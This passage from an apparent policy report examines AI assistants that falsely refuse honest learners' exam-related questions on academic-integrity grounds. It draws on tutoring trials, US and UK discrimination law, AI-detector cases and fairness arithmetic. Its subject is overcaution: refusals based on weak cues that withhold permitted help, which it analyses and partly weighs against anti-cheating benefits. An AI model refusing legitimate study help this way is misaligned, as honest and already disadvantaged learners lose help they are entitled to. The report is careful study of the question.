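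The available evidence on such skills is indirect:

- Advantaged students more often report lessons in which they assess AI-generated information, according to the OECD.
- Teachers in English schools with the most affluent intakes were more likely to have had formal AI training than those in the least affluent, at 26% compared with 18%, according to the Sutton Trust's *Artificial advantage?* (2025).
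- Among American parents with incomes of $75,000 or more, 56% had talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% of those with less than $30,000, as McClain and colleagues found.

Advance HE's *What incoming students actually know about AI* describes the differences in AI use among new university students as modest, but argues that they add up for someone who is less affluent, studies humanities and is the first in the family to attend university. This suggests that such students would also be slower to find a second assistant after a refusal, though judging AI output and knowing where else to ask are different skills.

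Money may also matter. In the poll by Stephenson and Armstrong, 17% of undergraduates said cost made them less likely to use AI tools, and 38% said their university provided some. A paid subscription might give a learner a better model or more messages, but not necessarily fewer refusals.

There is a strong case that these refusals matter little, because several capable assistants are free and a learner can paste the same question into another one in under a minute. Suppose two groups each send 1,000 honest requests and an assistant refuses 2% of them, or 20 per group. Suppose also that a second assistant would help with 80% of the refused requests, and that 90% of refused learners in the first group try one, compared with 60% in the second. About 6 requests from the first group and 10 from the second would still go without help. The second group does worse, but about 99% of its honest requests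 succeed.

Those numbers are invented, apart from the 2%, and they could be too optimistic. If two assistants react to the same exam wording, the second may refuse most of what the first refused. A learner without an answer key will also struggle to check the second assistant's answers. If it gives her a confident but wrong solution, she may learn the mistake, whereas the student with a tutor has someone who could catch it. Some learners won't try again. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, the most common reason undergraduates gave for being less likely to use AI was being accused of cheating, chosen by 42%. A refusal that mentions academic integrity could feel like a warning to someone with that worry.

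If honest students could easily switch to another assistant after a refusal, cheats could too, which would weaken the case for refusing. Cheats with money can also pay a person to write the essay. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 cheats who can afford this and 100 who can't, and 90 of the first group and 50 of the second get the work done some other way. The refusals would then have stopped 10 of the richer cheats and 50 of the poorer ones.

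A tutor might have kept some of those 50 from cheating. Pope told Spector that students who cheat may be struggling with the material and unable to get the help they need.

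## Whether AI tutoring narrows gaps, and what withholding answers does

If an assistant refuses to solve question 4 and the woman with the mechanics paper can't find help anywhere else, she loses whatever she would have learned from the solution. That could be a lot, or nothing if she would only have glanced at the final line. The refusal could even help her if she learns more by struggling on alone.

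No published trial seems to have measured this loss directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments where researchers gave some students an AI tutor and compared their later test scores with other students' scores. Most report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile if nobody else improved.

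### How everyone can gain while the gap grows

Suppose a school gives all its pupils an AI tutor for a year. Half the pupils come from better-off families, and everyone sits a test out of 100 before and after.

| Invented scores | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off pupils | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Worse-off pupils | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Average | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gap | 20 | 26 | |

Both groups gain and the average rises by 9 points, so the school could fairly call the tutor a success, but the gap grows from 20 points to 26. The worse-off pupils know more maths than they would have without the tutor, which helps them if they need the maths but helps less if they are competing with the other pupils for university places.

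Suppose the assistant falsely refuses the worse-off pupils often enough to halve their gain. They finish on 43, and the gap grows to 29. If the assistant instead refuses both groups often enough to halve their gains, the better-off pupils finish on 66 and the gap is 23. That is narrower than without refusals, but every pupil has learned less.

Refusals can therefore widen a gap even if AI tutoring does not narrow it. This happens when the refused pupils were already behind and would have learned something from the help.

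### Trials with students who had little other help

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank paper, describes a trial of a chatbot in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, interested students, who were about 15, entered a lottery for places in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. Those who attended worked in pairs at a shared computer, practising English with Microsoft Copilot, which was free and then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept them on task and supplied an opening prompt written to make Copilot act as a tutor rather than simply provide answers. Students who lost the lottery had only their normal lessons.

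The winners scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 SD higher on English alone. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

These are large effects for six weeks, but the winners also got up to 18 extra hours of study with a teacher in the room, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far this difference could have distorted the result, and the effect stayed positive. Excluding one large school, which supplied about a third of the sample, made more difference. The overall effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and was only weakly significant. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure in a check for the World Bank, so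 the calculations are sound, but reproducing them can't make up for the missing students.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. The researchers randomly chose five of 11 schools, where pupils used Rori on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Pupils in the other six schools did not use it. The 477 pupils who took tests in both February and August 2023 were about 12 years old on average. Those with Rori improved by 5.1 points out of 35 and the others by 2.1, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers put the extra cost at about $5 per pupil.

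That result is less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools but compared pupils as if they had assigned each one individually. With only 11 schools, one unusually good teacher or one disrupted term could account for some of the difference. The network that runs the schools also created Rori.

### Trials with students who had more help

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice for human tutors in a seven-week American trial in 2024. The tutors worked for a company that teaches maths to schoolchildren by online chat. The researchers gave about half of the 783 tutors a button that suggested what to write next, such as a question to guide the pupil's thinking. The 1,013 pupils were in grades three to six, and all had performed below grade level the previous spring. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time when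 their tutor had the button and 62% when the tutor did not. The researchers found no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting one because most pupils had switched between tutors with and without the tool.

The trials published in 2026 are larger. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and simulated clients, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get them immediately or a term later. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with the tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The interval is wide because the researchers randomised classes rather than students, and only 44 class-terms counted towards the exam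 result.

Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT on their own. If so, the 0.32 SD measures how much a tool designed for the course adds to that help, not what students would lose if every assistant refused them.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared help with no help more cleanly. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, took a practice version of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos before taking a second test. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent overall, though the researchers could not establish this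 for the verbal questions alone.

An hour with the cheapest AI tutor in that trial cost about 7 cents, compared with a market rate of $75 for a human. This makes AI help valuable to a student who can't pay for a human tutor. But the participants took the second test straight after the tutoring, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) also found, in a smaller British trial, that pupils with an AI maths tutor did at least as well as pupils with human tutors. Expert tutors checked each of the AI's messages before the pupil saw it, and approved about three-quarters of them with at most a character or two changed.

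### Who gained most

In Nigeria, students at all levels benefited, as in the invented school above, but stronger and richer students gained more than weaker and poorer ones. De Simone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar technology held back the poorer students, some of whom had hardly used a computer before. If that is right, part of the difference might disappear with practice.

Girls in the trial started behind boys and gained more, so the gap between them narrowed. The researchers advise caution because the sample included a girls-only school that had done worse than the others before the trial, and something particular to that school might explain the difference in gains.

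Results from Taipei suggest the opposite about prior attainment. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught a five-month Python course at ten high schools. Every student had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until the student had made a substantial effort. For half the students, an algorithm chose each practice problem to suit their progress, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. Among the 770 students analysed, the personalised sequence raised scores by 0.15 SD on a written exam taken without AI.

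| Students in Taipei | Gain from personalised problems |
|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.22 SD |
| Students with some Python already | 0.01 SD |
| Lower-tier schools | 0.17 SD |
| Higher-tier schools | 0.04 SD |

Chung and colleagues suggest that this kind of tutoring may help close gaps. The pattern is encouraging, but it could be chance. Based on the published p-values, the difference between beginners and experienced students is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the difference between school tiers is about 0.9 times (the usual standard is about 2). The trial tested the choice of problems, and both groups had the chatbot, so the results can't show whether the chatbot itself helped beginners more.

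Tutor CoPilot helped pupils of low-rated tutors most. Their pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, roughly the rate for pupils of better-rated tutors without the tool, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. About two-thirds of the pupils were economically disadvantaged, so the tool might also help them catch up with children in richer districts, but the trial included no such district. The Nigerian and Ghanaian results have the same limitation. A programme could widen the gap between richer and poorer students within a Nigerian school while narrowing the gap between that school and a nearby private school.

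Henkel and colleagues did not break down Rori's effect by wealth, sex or ability. One hint that weaker pupils caught up is that the spread of scores shrank more among pupils with Rori (from 8.7 points to 7.3) than among the others (from 8.8 to 8.1). But some of the older pupils had full marks on the first test and could not improve, which would also narrow the spread as other pupils got better. The pupils who missed the second test had scored lower on the first, so the trial provides the least evidence about the pupils furthest behind.

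Li and colleagues report their main results as averages over all students and say the trial was too small to compare tools or settings.

Evidence on second-language learners is thinner still. The students in Nigeria were studying English, which many of them probably did not speak at home, but the paper doesn't compare them by home language. Wang and colleagues adjusted their results for limited English proficiency but didn't report a separate effect for those pupils. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, tested interactive homework with high school students learning English as a second language. Such a trial can show that these students benefit, but finding out whether they benefit more or less than others requires a comparison with native speakers doing similar work. None of the trials described here made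 that comparison.

### When finished answers reduce learning

The trials so far suggest that students learn from good AI help, so they learn less when an AI refuses to give it. However, a trial in Turkey suggests that some kinds of AI help reduce learning.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had their textbook and notes, some had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. For every problem, teachers had also given this last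 version the correct answer and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Score on practice problems | Score in the exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot with teacher-designed hints | 65% | 32% |

Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 5.4 percentage points (about 0.2 SD) lower in the exam than students who had used only books. The widely reported 17% fall is the same difference as a share of the 32% that the book-only students scored. Students whose chatbot gave hints scored about the same as the book-only students. The paper's 2025 journal title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, fits these results better than its original title.

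The students seem to have copied the unrestricted chatbot's answers. Their most common messages were plain requests for the answer and pasted copies of the question. The chatbot was right only about half the time, and its mistakes lowered practice scores. Students should have been able to catch its arithmetic errors, but these lowered scores about as much as its errors of method, which suggests that many students were not reading the solutions closely.

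Practice scores would also have misled anyone watching the gap between students. The unrestricted chatbot raised the practice scores of students with below-average grades by 18 points and those of stronger students by 10, so the weaker students appeared to be catching up. In the exam, the spread of scores was no narrower than in classes without a chatbot. The researchers found no clear sign that the chatbot's effect on exam scores depended on earlier grades, access to a private tutor or hours of study. (This was not a deprived group. Some 62% of the students in the main sample had private tutoring.)

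There is a serious case that withholding answers helps the learners whom false refusals are supposed to harm. If the chatbot had refused every request for a finished answer, the Turkish students would still have had their books, and on these figures they would have scored about 5 points higher in the exam. The Pew survey found that poorer American teenagers are more likely than richer ones to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. If much of that use is copying, they have the most to lose from an assistant that always gives the answer, and one that refused them more often might narrow the gap in what students can do alone. The loss per refusal in the formula for burden would then be negative, and the group refused most often could benefit most.

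On this view, complaints from learners who were refused would not settle the matter either. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. A learner may feel that a refusal deprived her of an explanation when it actually kept her from believing she understood something she didn't.

Other research supports parts of this argument. In experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked with an AI assistant and then without one. Those who said they had asked it for direct answers later solved fewer problems and skipped more than other participants, and did worse than on their own earlier test. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes the June 2026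 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

### Hints, checking and flat refusals

The Turkish trial supports giving hints instead of answers, but it is much weaker evidence for flat refusals because no group in it was refused outright. Students with the restricted chatbot could keep asking, and it would explain a mistake or reveal the next step if they were still stuck. Students without a chatbot had a textbook, their notes and a teacher who had just solved similar examples on the board. The woman with the mechanics paper might have none of these. If an assistant refuses her and offers only the general idea, she would then have less help than either group.

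The restricted chatbot's instructions also required it to say whether a student's own answer was correct, and to accept equivalent forms of the right answer. A learner who calculates 4.2 metres per second and asks if that is right has already done the work that copying would have replaced. An assistant trying to prevent cheating might still refuse to confirm her answer because it is for an exam question, and so withhold help that the Turkish teachers thought safe enough to build into their tutor.

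Full solutions can teach too. Rori gives a struggling pupil a hint and then a worked solution, and pupils who used it improved more than those who didn't. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* also wrote practice problems with answer keys. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, comes close to comparing help with no help. People who got maths help written by ChatGPT, including worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. People who got help written by human tutors improved less than the ChatGPT group, but not significantly less.

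Whether students attempt a problem before seeing the answer may matter more than whether they see it at all. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. The trial can't show that this requirement produced the gain, but it does show that instructors can impose it and still get good results overall.

The Turkish students also had a reason to copy that many honest learners lack, because their practice scores counted towards their final grades. Someone working through an old exam paper at home could still read a solution, think she understands it and be unable to reproduce it the next day, but she gets no marks for copying. So the harm measured in a graded classroom is probably a poor guide to the harm she would suffer.

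The Turkish result may still apply to current models, even though GPT-4 made many mistakes and they make far fewer. Bastani and colleagues blame the harm mainly on copying, and they found no evidence that the chatbot's errors of method carried over into the matching exam questions. A more accurate chatbot would give students even better answers to copy.

Disadvantaged learners also don't need finished answers to benefit from AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for socioeconomically disadvantaged students. The programme prohibited the AI from doing students' work for them and concentrated on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that AI used in this way can help students learn to manage their own studies. A school could use a tutor mode to set similar limits for every pupil.

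### What a single refusal costs

None of these trials compared students whose honest requests an assistant refused with students whose requests it answered. They measured the effect of a whole programme of help, which gives at best a rough idea of how much one refusal might harm a student's learning.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that each 90-minute session attended in Nigeria added about 0.03 SD. If a learner makes ten equally useful requests in a session, one refusal that she never makes up for would reduce her gain by about 0.003 SD, which no ordinary exam could detect. The gain in *StudentBench* was larger, at about 6 percentage points for an hour. With ten equally useful requests in that hour, one such refusal would reduce the gain by about 0.6 percentage points, or about a sixth of a question on a 27-question test.

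Some requests are more useful than others. A refusal could waste a learner's whole evening if she is stuck on the step that the rest of the topic depends on, or it might do no harm because she works out the answer five minutes later. But based on the arithmetic, an occasional refusal seems to do little damage to what most people learn.

If an assistant refuses most questions from a learner who has no other help, she could lose something closer to the benefit of a whole programme, which was 0.2 to 0.4 SD in Nigeria and Ghana.

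Whether the average loss is positive also depends on how people would have used the answers. Let *q* be the share of refused honest requests where the learner would have studied the answer, *g* what she would have gained from studying it, and *h* the harm to a learner who would have copied it without thinking. Then

**average loss per unrecovered refusal = q × g − (1 − q) × h**

Refusals do more harm than good to honest learners when *q* is greater than *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*). If studying an answer helps as much as copying it hurts, this happens when more than half of them would have studied it. If studying helps twice as much as copying hurts, it happens when more than a third would have. In the Turkish classrooms *q* was probably low, since most conversations with the unrestricted chatbot included a bare request for the answer. It is probably much higher among adults who choose to work through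 old exam papers. Honest learners don't always study the answer, since a student whose teacher allows AI can still copy her practice answers and learn nothing.

The figures for the invented groups at the start of the report are also based on the assumption that learners without other help lose twice as much as everyone else from a refusal they don't recover from. The trials don't support any particular ratio. In Nigeria the richer students gained more from the sessions, which suggests they would also have lost more without them, while the results from Taipei lean towards beginners. If the loss were the same for everyone, the burden on non-native speakers without other help would fall from 12 to 6. That would still be six times the burden on native speakers with other help, because the non-native speakers would face more refusals and recover from fewer of them. Test scores also leave out the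 stakes, since two learners might lose the same half mark and only one of them might fail an exam because of it.

A fairly simple trial could measure the loss. Volunteers would attempt practice problems and then ask an assistant whatever they liked. For each problem, researchers would randomly set the assistant to give a full solution, give hints, check the learner's own attempt, or refuse and offer only the general idea. Refused learners could look for help elsewhere, and the researchers would record whether they found it and how long it took. Everyone would then face similar problems without help, preferably a few weeks later. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found especially little evidence on whether learning lasts or carries over to new problems. The trial would need enough second-language learners and enough people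 without tutors or answer keys to compare their losses with everyone else's.

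## When an unequal burden is unjustified

Even if an audit found that integrity refusals burden non-native speakers or under-resourced learners more than other people, the refusals might still be justified. A physics exam written in English also disadvantages people who learned English late, and few would call every such exam unfair. American courts developed a test for separating justified burdens from unjustified ones, and it is useful even where the underlying law does not apply.

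### The disparate-impact test

The test comes from employment law. In the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, the case about a promotion test described earlier, the Court held that an employer cannot keep a test that is neutral on its face, and even neutral in intent, if it "freezes" the results of past discrimination. Under the test as courts now apply it, the person complaining first shows that a rule burdens one group more than others. Whoever applies the rule must then show that it serves a legitimate need. Even then, the complainant can win by pointing to an alternative that meets the need and does less harm. (The Court added this last step in 1975, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*.)

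A complainant would struggle to show the unequal effect of integrity refusals, because nobody has published refusal rates for honest coursework requests by first language or access to help. Refusal rates alone also wouldn't show whether some groups recover from a refusal more often than others.

Preventing cheating is a legitimate need, but a particular refusal may not serve it. Duke Power lost because its test did not measure skills essential for the jobs. A cue has the same defect if it is about as common among honest users as among cheats. Mark allocations were almost useless as evidence in the earlier invented example, so a company could hardly defend refusals based on them. A statement that the exam ends in a few minutes would be a much better reason to refuse. Even a good cue does little for honest students if most of the cheats it catches switch to another assistant.

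A developer could look for an alternative by comparing instructions, as Meguimtsop and Acuna did when they tested two on research misconduct. A list of principles stopped almost as much misconduct as an instruction to assess each request first, and caused a third fewer false refusals. A developer would find it hard to justify keeping the instruction to assess each request if its false refusals fell mainly on one group. The experiments did not compare groups, though, and an alternative with fewer false refusals overall could still leave one group with most of them.

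### American law after 2025

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including public schools and most colleges. The statute itself covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal agencies had regulations that also forbade practices with a discriminatory effect.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. The Court assumed without deciding that the regulations themselves were valid. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) explain in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* that the ruling made enforcement by the Department of Education more important.

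The agencies have since withdrawn the regulations. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The US Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed this liability from the department's rules in December 2025, and the US Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The US Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) took effect on 24 July 2026.

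The main argument for the change is that liability for unequal effects encourages unequal treatment. According to the US Department of Justice, a school that wants to avoid liability has to track outcomes by race and may then adjust its decisions to balance them, which the Constitution forbids. The US Department of Education also objects that the old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation. This objection seems inconsistent with the three-step test, which still let a school defend a rule by showing a legitimate need. Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the office sometimes found no unjustified impact. A defender of the change could answer that schools might alter their numbers just to avoid an investigation.

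About 60 civil rights and education groups condemned the new rule, which the department issued without asking for public comment. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expect a legal challenge. They say the civil rights office will now pursue only claims of intentional discrimination, while state civil rights laws remain in force.

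The US Department of Education has also rescinded its guidance on AI, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in November 2024, and keeps it online for historical purposes only. In the document's first example, a teacher runs book reports through a free AI-text detector that makes few mistakes with native speakers but many with non-native speakers. It flags the only two pupils in the class who are still learning English, neither of whom used AI. The teacher fails them both, and when a parent appeals, the principal trusts the software. The department wrote that it would probably have reason to investigate such a complaint.

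The guidance did not explicitly base that example on the regulations about unequal effects. Its stated concern was that the pupils might be unable to take part equally in lessons, and it described a separate duty under Title VI to help English learners do so. A complaint based on that duty might still be possible, but the guidance never had the force of law, and a federal office that pursues only intentional discrimination may not take up the complaint.

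Even in 2024, none of this would have helped the woman with the mechanics paper. Title VI applies to recipients of federal money, and selling subscriptions to the public doesn't make a company a recipient. The statute also doesn't cover income, so it wouldn't help a native speaker who can't afford a tutor. A college that gave its students an assistant might be responsible for how the assistant treated them, but a student suing under Title VI would have to prove intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted in *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977) that unequal effects can be part of that proof, though they are rarely enough alone.

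### British and European law

British law comes closer to covering a consumer assistant. The *Equality Act 2010* forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everybody puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act covers education and both free and paid services offered to the public.

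First language is not a protected characteristic, but race is, and race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. A practice that disadvantages non-native speakers could therefore qualify by disadvantaging people of particular national origins. Since January 2024, the Act has also protected people who lack the characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage from the practice. Someone of British origin who grew up in Argentina and learned English late might have a claim alongside Argentinians.

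Poverty is not a protected characteristic under the *Equality Act 2010*. The Act does require certain public authorities to consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions, but this duty is not in force in England.

A claimant does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages her group. In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a skills test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that showing the disadvantage was enough. By the same reasoning, a refused learner would not have to establish whether the assistant had reacted to her grammar, her bluntness or the exam question she pasted.

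Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, also noted that a disadvantage can arise from the combination of two practices. A university might publish old exams without solutions while an assistant declines to solve exam questions. Neither practice would do much harm alone, but together they could leave a learner with no way to check her work.

The claimants in *Essop* had figures because the Home Office had commissioned a report from occupational psychologists. Learners have no comparable figures for AI assistants. A court would also first have to decide whether the Act applied to a service run from California, and the company would argue that its refusals were a proportionate way of discouraging cheating. No British court seems to have considered a claim of this kind.

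The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, assessing what students have learned, deciding what level of education they should receive, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. High-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Software that watches students through a webcam during an exam is clearly on the list. A cheating detector for homework essays is a less certain case, though it might count as assessment if its score affected the mark. A general assistant that refuses to solve a problem because it suspects cheating is not intended for any of these uses, even if its guess resembles what an exam monitor does.

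### Decisions about AI detectors

Courts and ombudsmen have considered false suspicion mainly in disputes about AI-text detectors. The decisions described here depended on how universities handled the accusations. In these cases, the courts and ombudsmen did not find any detector discriminatory or determine its accuracy.

Orion Newby, an autistic student at Adelphi University in New York, wrote an essay for a course on world civilisation in November 2024, with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby's professor marked it zero and reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. In the Supreme Court, Nassau County's *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and told the university to clear his record. (In New York, the Supreme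 Court is a trial court.)

The professor had weakened the accusation himself by emailing Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraging him to tell the office again that he had not used AI. The judge also found that the university had broken its own rules. It gave Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice and ignored results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. The official who issued the finding also handled the appeal. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby did not use AI, but the judge decided only that the university's finding had no valid basis.

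The case shows how much overturning a penalty can depend on money. Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion. A student whose family couldn't afford a lawyer might have attended the workshop and kept the mark on her record. Newby also had a written code that promised students a meaningful hearing. His case would have been weaker without it, because New York courts give private universities broad discretion.

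In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities for free. A case summary in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) concerns the student mentioned earlier who searched Google for synonyms. After Turnitin flagged an assignment, the university questioned the student about it in a viva (an oral examination). It then found the student guilty of unacknowledged AI use and collusion, and lowered their overall degree mark by 10%. The OIA concluded that the panel had misrepresented what the student said and had not shown what evidence proved AI misconduct. It also criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. But the OIA thought the collusion finding was reasonable, because another person had helped the student more than the university's proofreading rules allowed.

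Another international student had used Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The university gave them a mark of zero after a viva, without sharing its evidence beforehand. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had not meaningfully considered the student's explanation. In the case of the autistic student whose work a detector flagged twice, the OIA also found that the university had not properly considered the student's evidence. The university later decided that there had been no misconduct. But the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it.

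The OIA's *Casework note* describes the number of complaints about AI as low, and suggests that students who receive a light penalty may be less likely to complain. It puts the burden of proof on the university and tells universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI could be biased against someone whose first language is not English. A learner refused by an AI assistant usually gets neither of these protections. She doesn't learn which cue counted against her, and no person reviews her case.

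### Honest rivals

The law's limited reach does not make the refusals fair. Whether they are fair depends partly on what cheating does to other students.

Suppose 300 students compete for 100 scholarships awarded on coursework marks. Ten who would otherwise miss out get an AI assistant to write their coursework and finish in the top 100. Ten honest students miss out instead, and will probably never find out why. One of them might be a non-native speaker who wrote every sentence herself, or someone who could not afford a tutor. An assistant that always helps could therefore harm the same groups that false refusals harm.

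These losses can be much larger than the loss from a single refusal, which probably does little harm to most people's learning. If refusals saved two of those scholarships and denied 40 honest learners one practice answer each, many people, perhaps including some of the 40, would think the exchange worthwhile.

Cheating can harm honest students even when they are not competing for a fixed number of places. If employers stop trusting a degree, graduates have a harder time proving what they can do. Graduates with family contacts may find work anyway, but those without them depend more on the degree.

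But this argument supports refusals only where they stop cheating that would affect someone else. The woman with the mechanics paper is not competing with anyone, so solving a six-year-old exam question for her does not disadvantage an honest student unless the university reuses its questions. Even then, anyone with a textbook and a friend willing to help could prepare the answer too.

### Honest users who pay for other people's cheating

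An honest learner who is refused an answer bears a burden so that others may benefit. She agreed to terms of service that forbid cheating, but that is different from agreeing to go without help because other people cheat. She also cannot appeal the refusal. If she is poor or writes in her second language, the refusal may add to a disadvantage she already had, the kind of harm Altman and colleagues count as unfair.

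Precautions against a dishonest minority are easier to justify when they apply to everyone than when they depend on guesses about individuals. Exam candidates accept having to leave their phones outside the room, although most would never have used them to cheat. The inconvenience is small, every candidate shares it, and each gains from a fair exam. When an AI refuses requests that look suspicious, the burden falls only on the people who made them, and someone studying alone gets nothing in return.

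One might object that honest rivals are innocent too. They never consented to losing places to cheats, and they have nobody to appeal to. An auditor could in principle identify each refused learner from the company's records but not the rivals, but that doesn't make the rivals' loss less important.

Responsibility may be a better reason for treating the two harms differently. The company's product directly withholds help when it refuses an honest learner, whereas a student who hands in an essay the assistant wrote takes the decisive step himself. The company still contributed, and the more clearly the student announced his plan, the less it can blame him alone. That is a good reason for refusing someone who says he is sitting an exam now, but a weak one for refusing someone because her question is worth 12 marks.

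A company whose AI solves exam questions for most of the public needs a reason to turn particular people away, and a guess based on a weak cue is a poor reason. The company might answer that it owes nobody a worked solution, but that would be a good defence only if its service solved exam questions for no one.

### Why two standards of fairness conflict

A company that wanted to treat groups fairly might try to give honest members of each group the same chance of being refused. It might also want its refusals to be correct equally often in each group. If the groups cheat at different rates, it generally can't do both.

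Two invented groups, Red and Blue, have 1,000 users each. In Red, 200 users are cheating, and in Blue, 500 are. The groups don't stand for any real people, and the rates might differ only because Blue's members have a take-home exam this week. The assistant refuses 60% of the cheating users in each group.

| Invented policy | Group | Cheats refused | Honest users refused | False refusal rate | Refusals that are correct |
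|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false refusal rates | Red | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 10% | 60% |
| Equal false refusal rates | Blue | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 10% | 86% |
| Equally reliable refusals | Red | 120 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 75% |
| Equally reliable refusals | Blue | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 20% | 75% |

Under the first policy, honest users in both groups are equally likely to be refused, but a refusal in Red is much more likely to be a mistake than one in Blue. Under the second, a refusal is equally likely to be a mistake in either group, but an honest user in Blue is four times as likely to be refused as one in Red.

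The conflict follows from the earlier formula for the share of refusals that are false. If *v* is the share that are correct, rearranging gives

**f = t × p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v**

where *f* is the false refusal rate, *t* the share of cheats refused and *p* the share of users who are cheating. The term *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the number of cheats per honest user, which is 0.25 in Red and 1 in Blue. If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, *f* must be four times as high in Blue. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in work on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

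The company could avoid this conflict by stopping a smaller share of Blue's cheats. Starting from the second policy, the assistant could ignore a random three-quarters of its suspicions about Blue's members. It would then refuse 25 honest users and 75 cheats in Blue, so the false refusal rate would be 5% and 75% of refusals would be correct, as in Red. But it would stop only 15% of Blue's cheats, compared with 60% of Red's, and this would disadvantage the honest people competing with Blue's cheats. The conflict would also disappear if the assistant never refused an honest user, which would require much better evidence than a pasted question provides.

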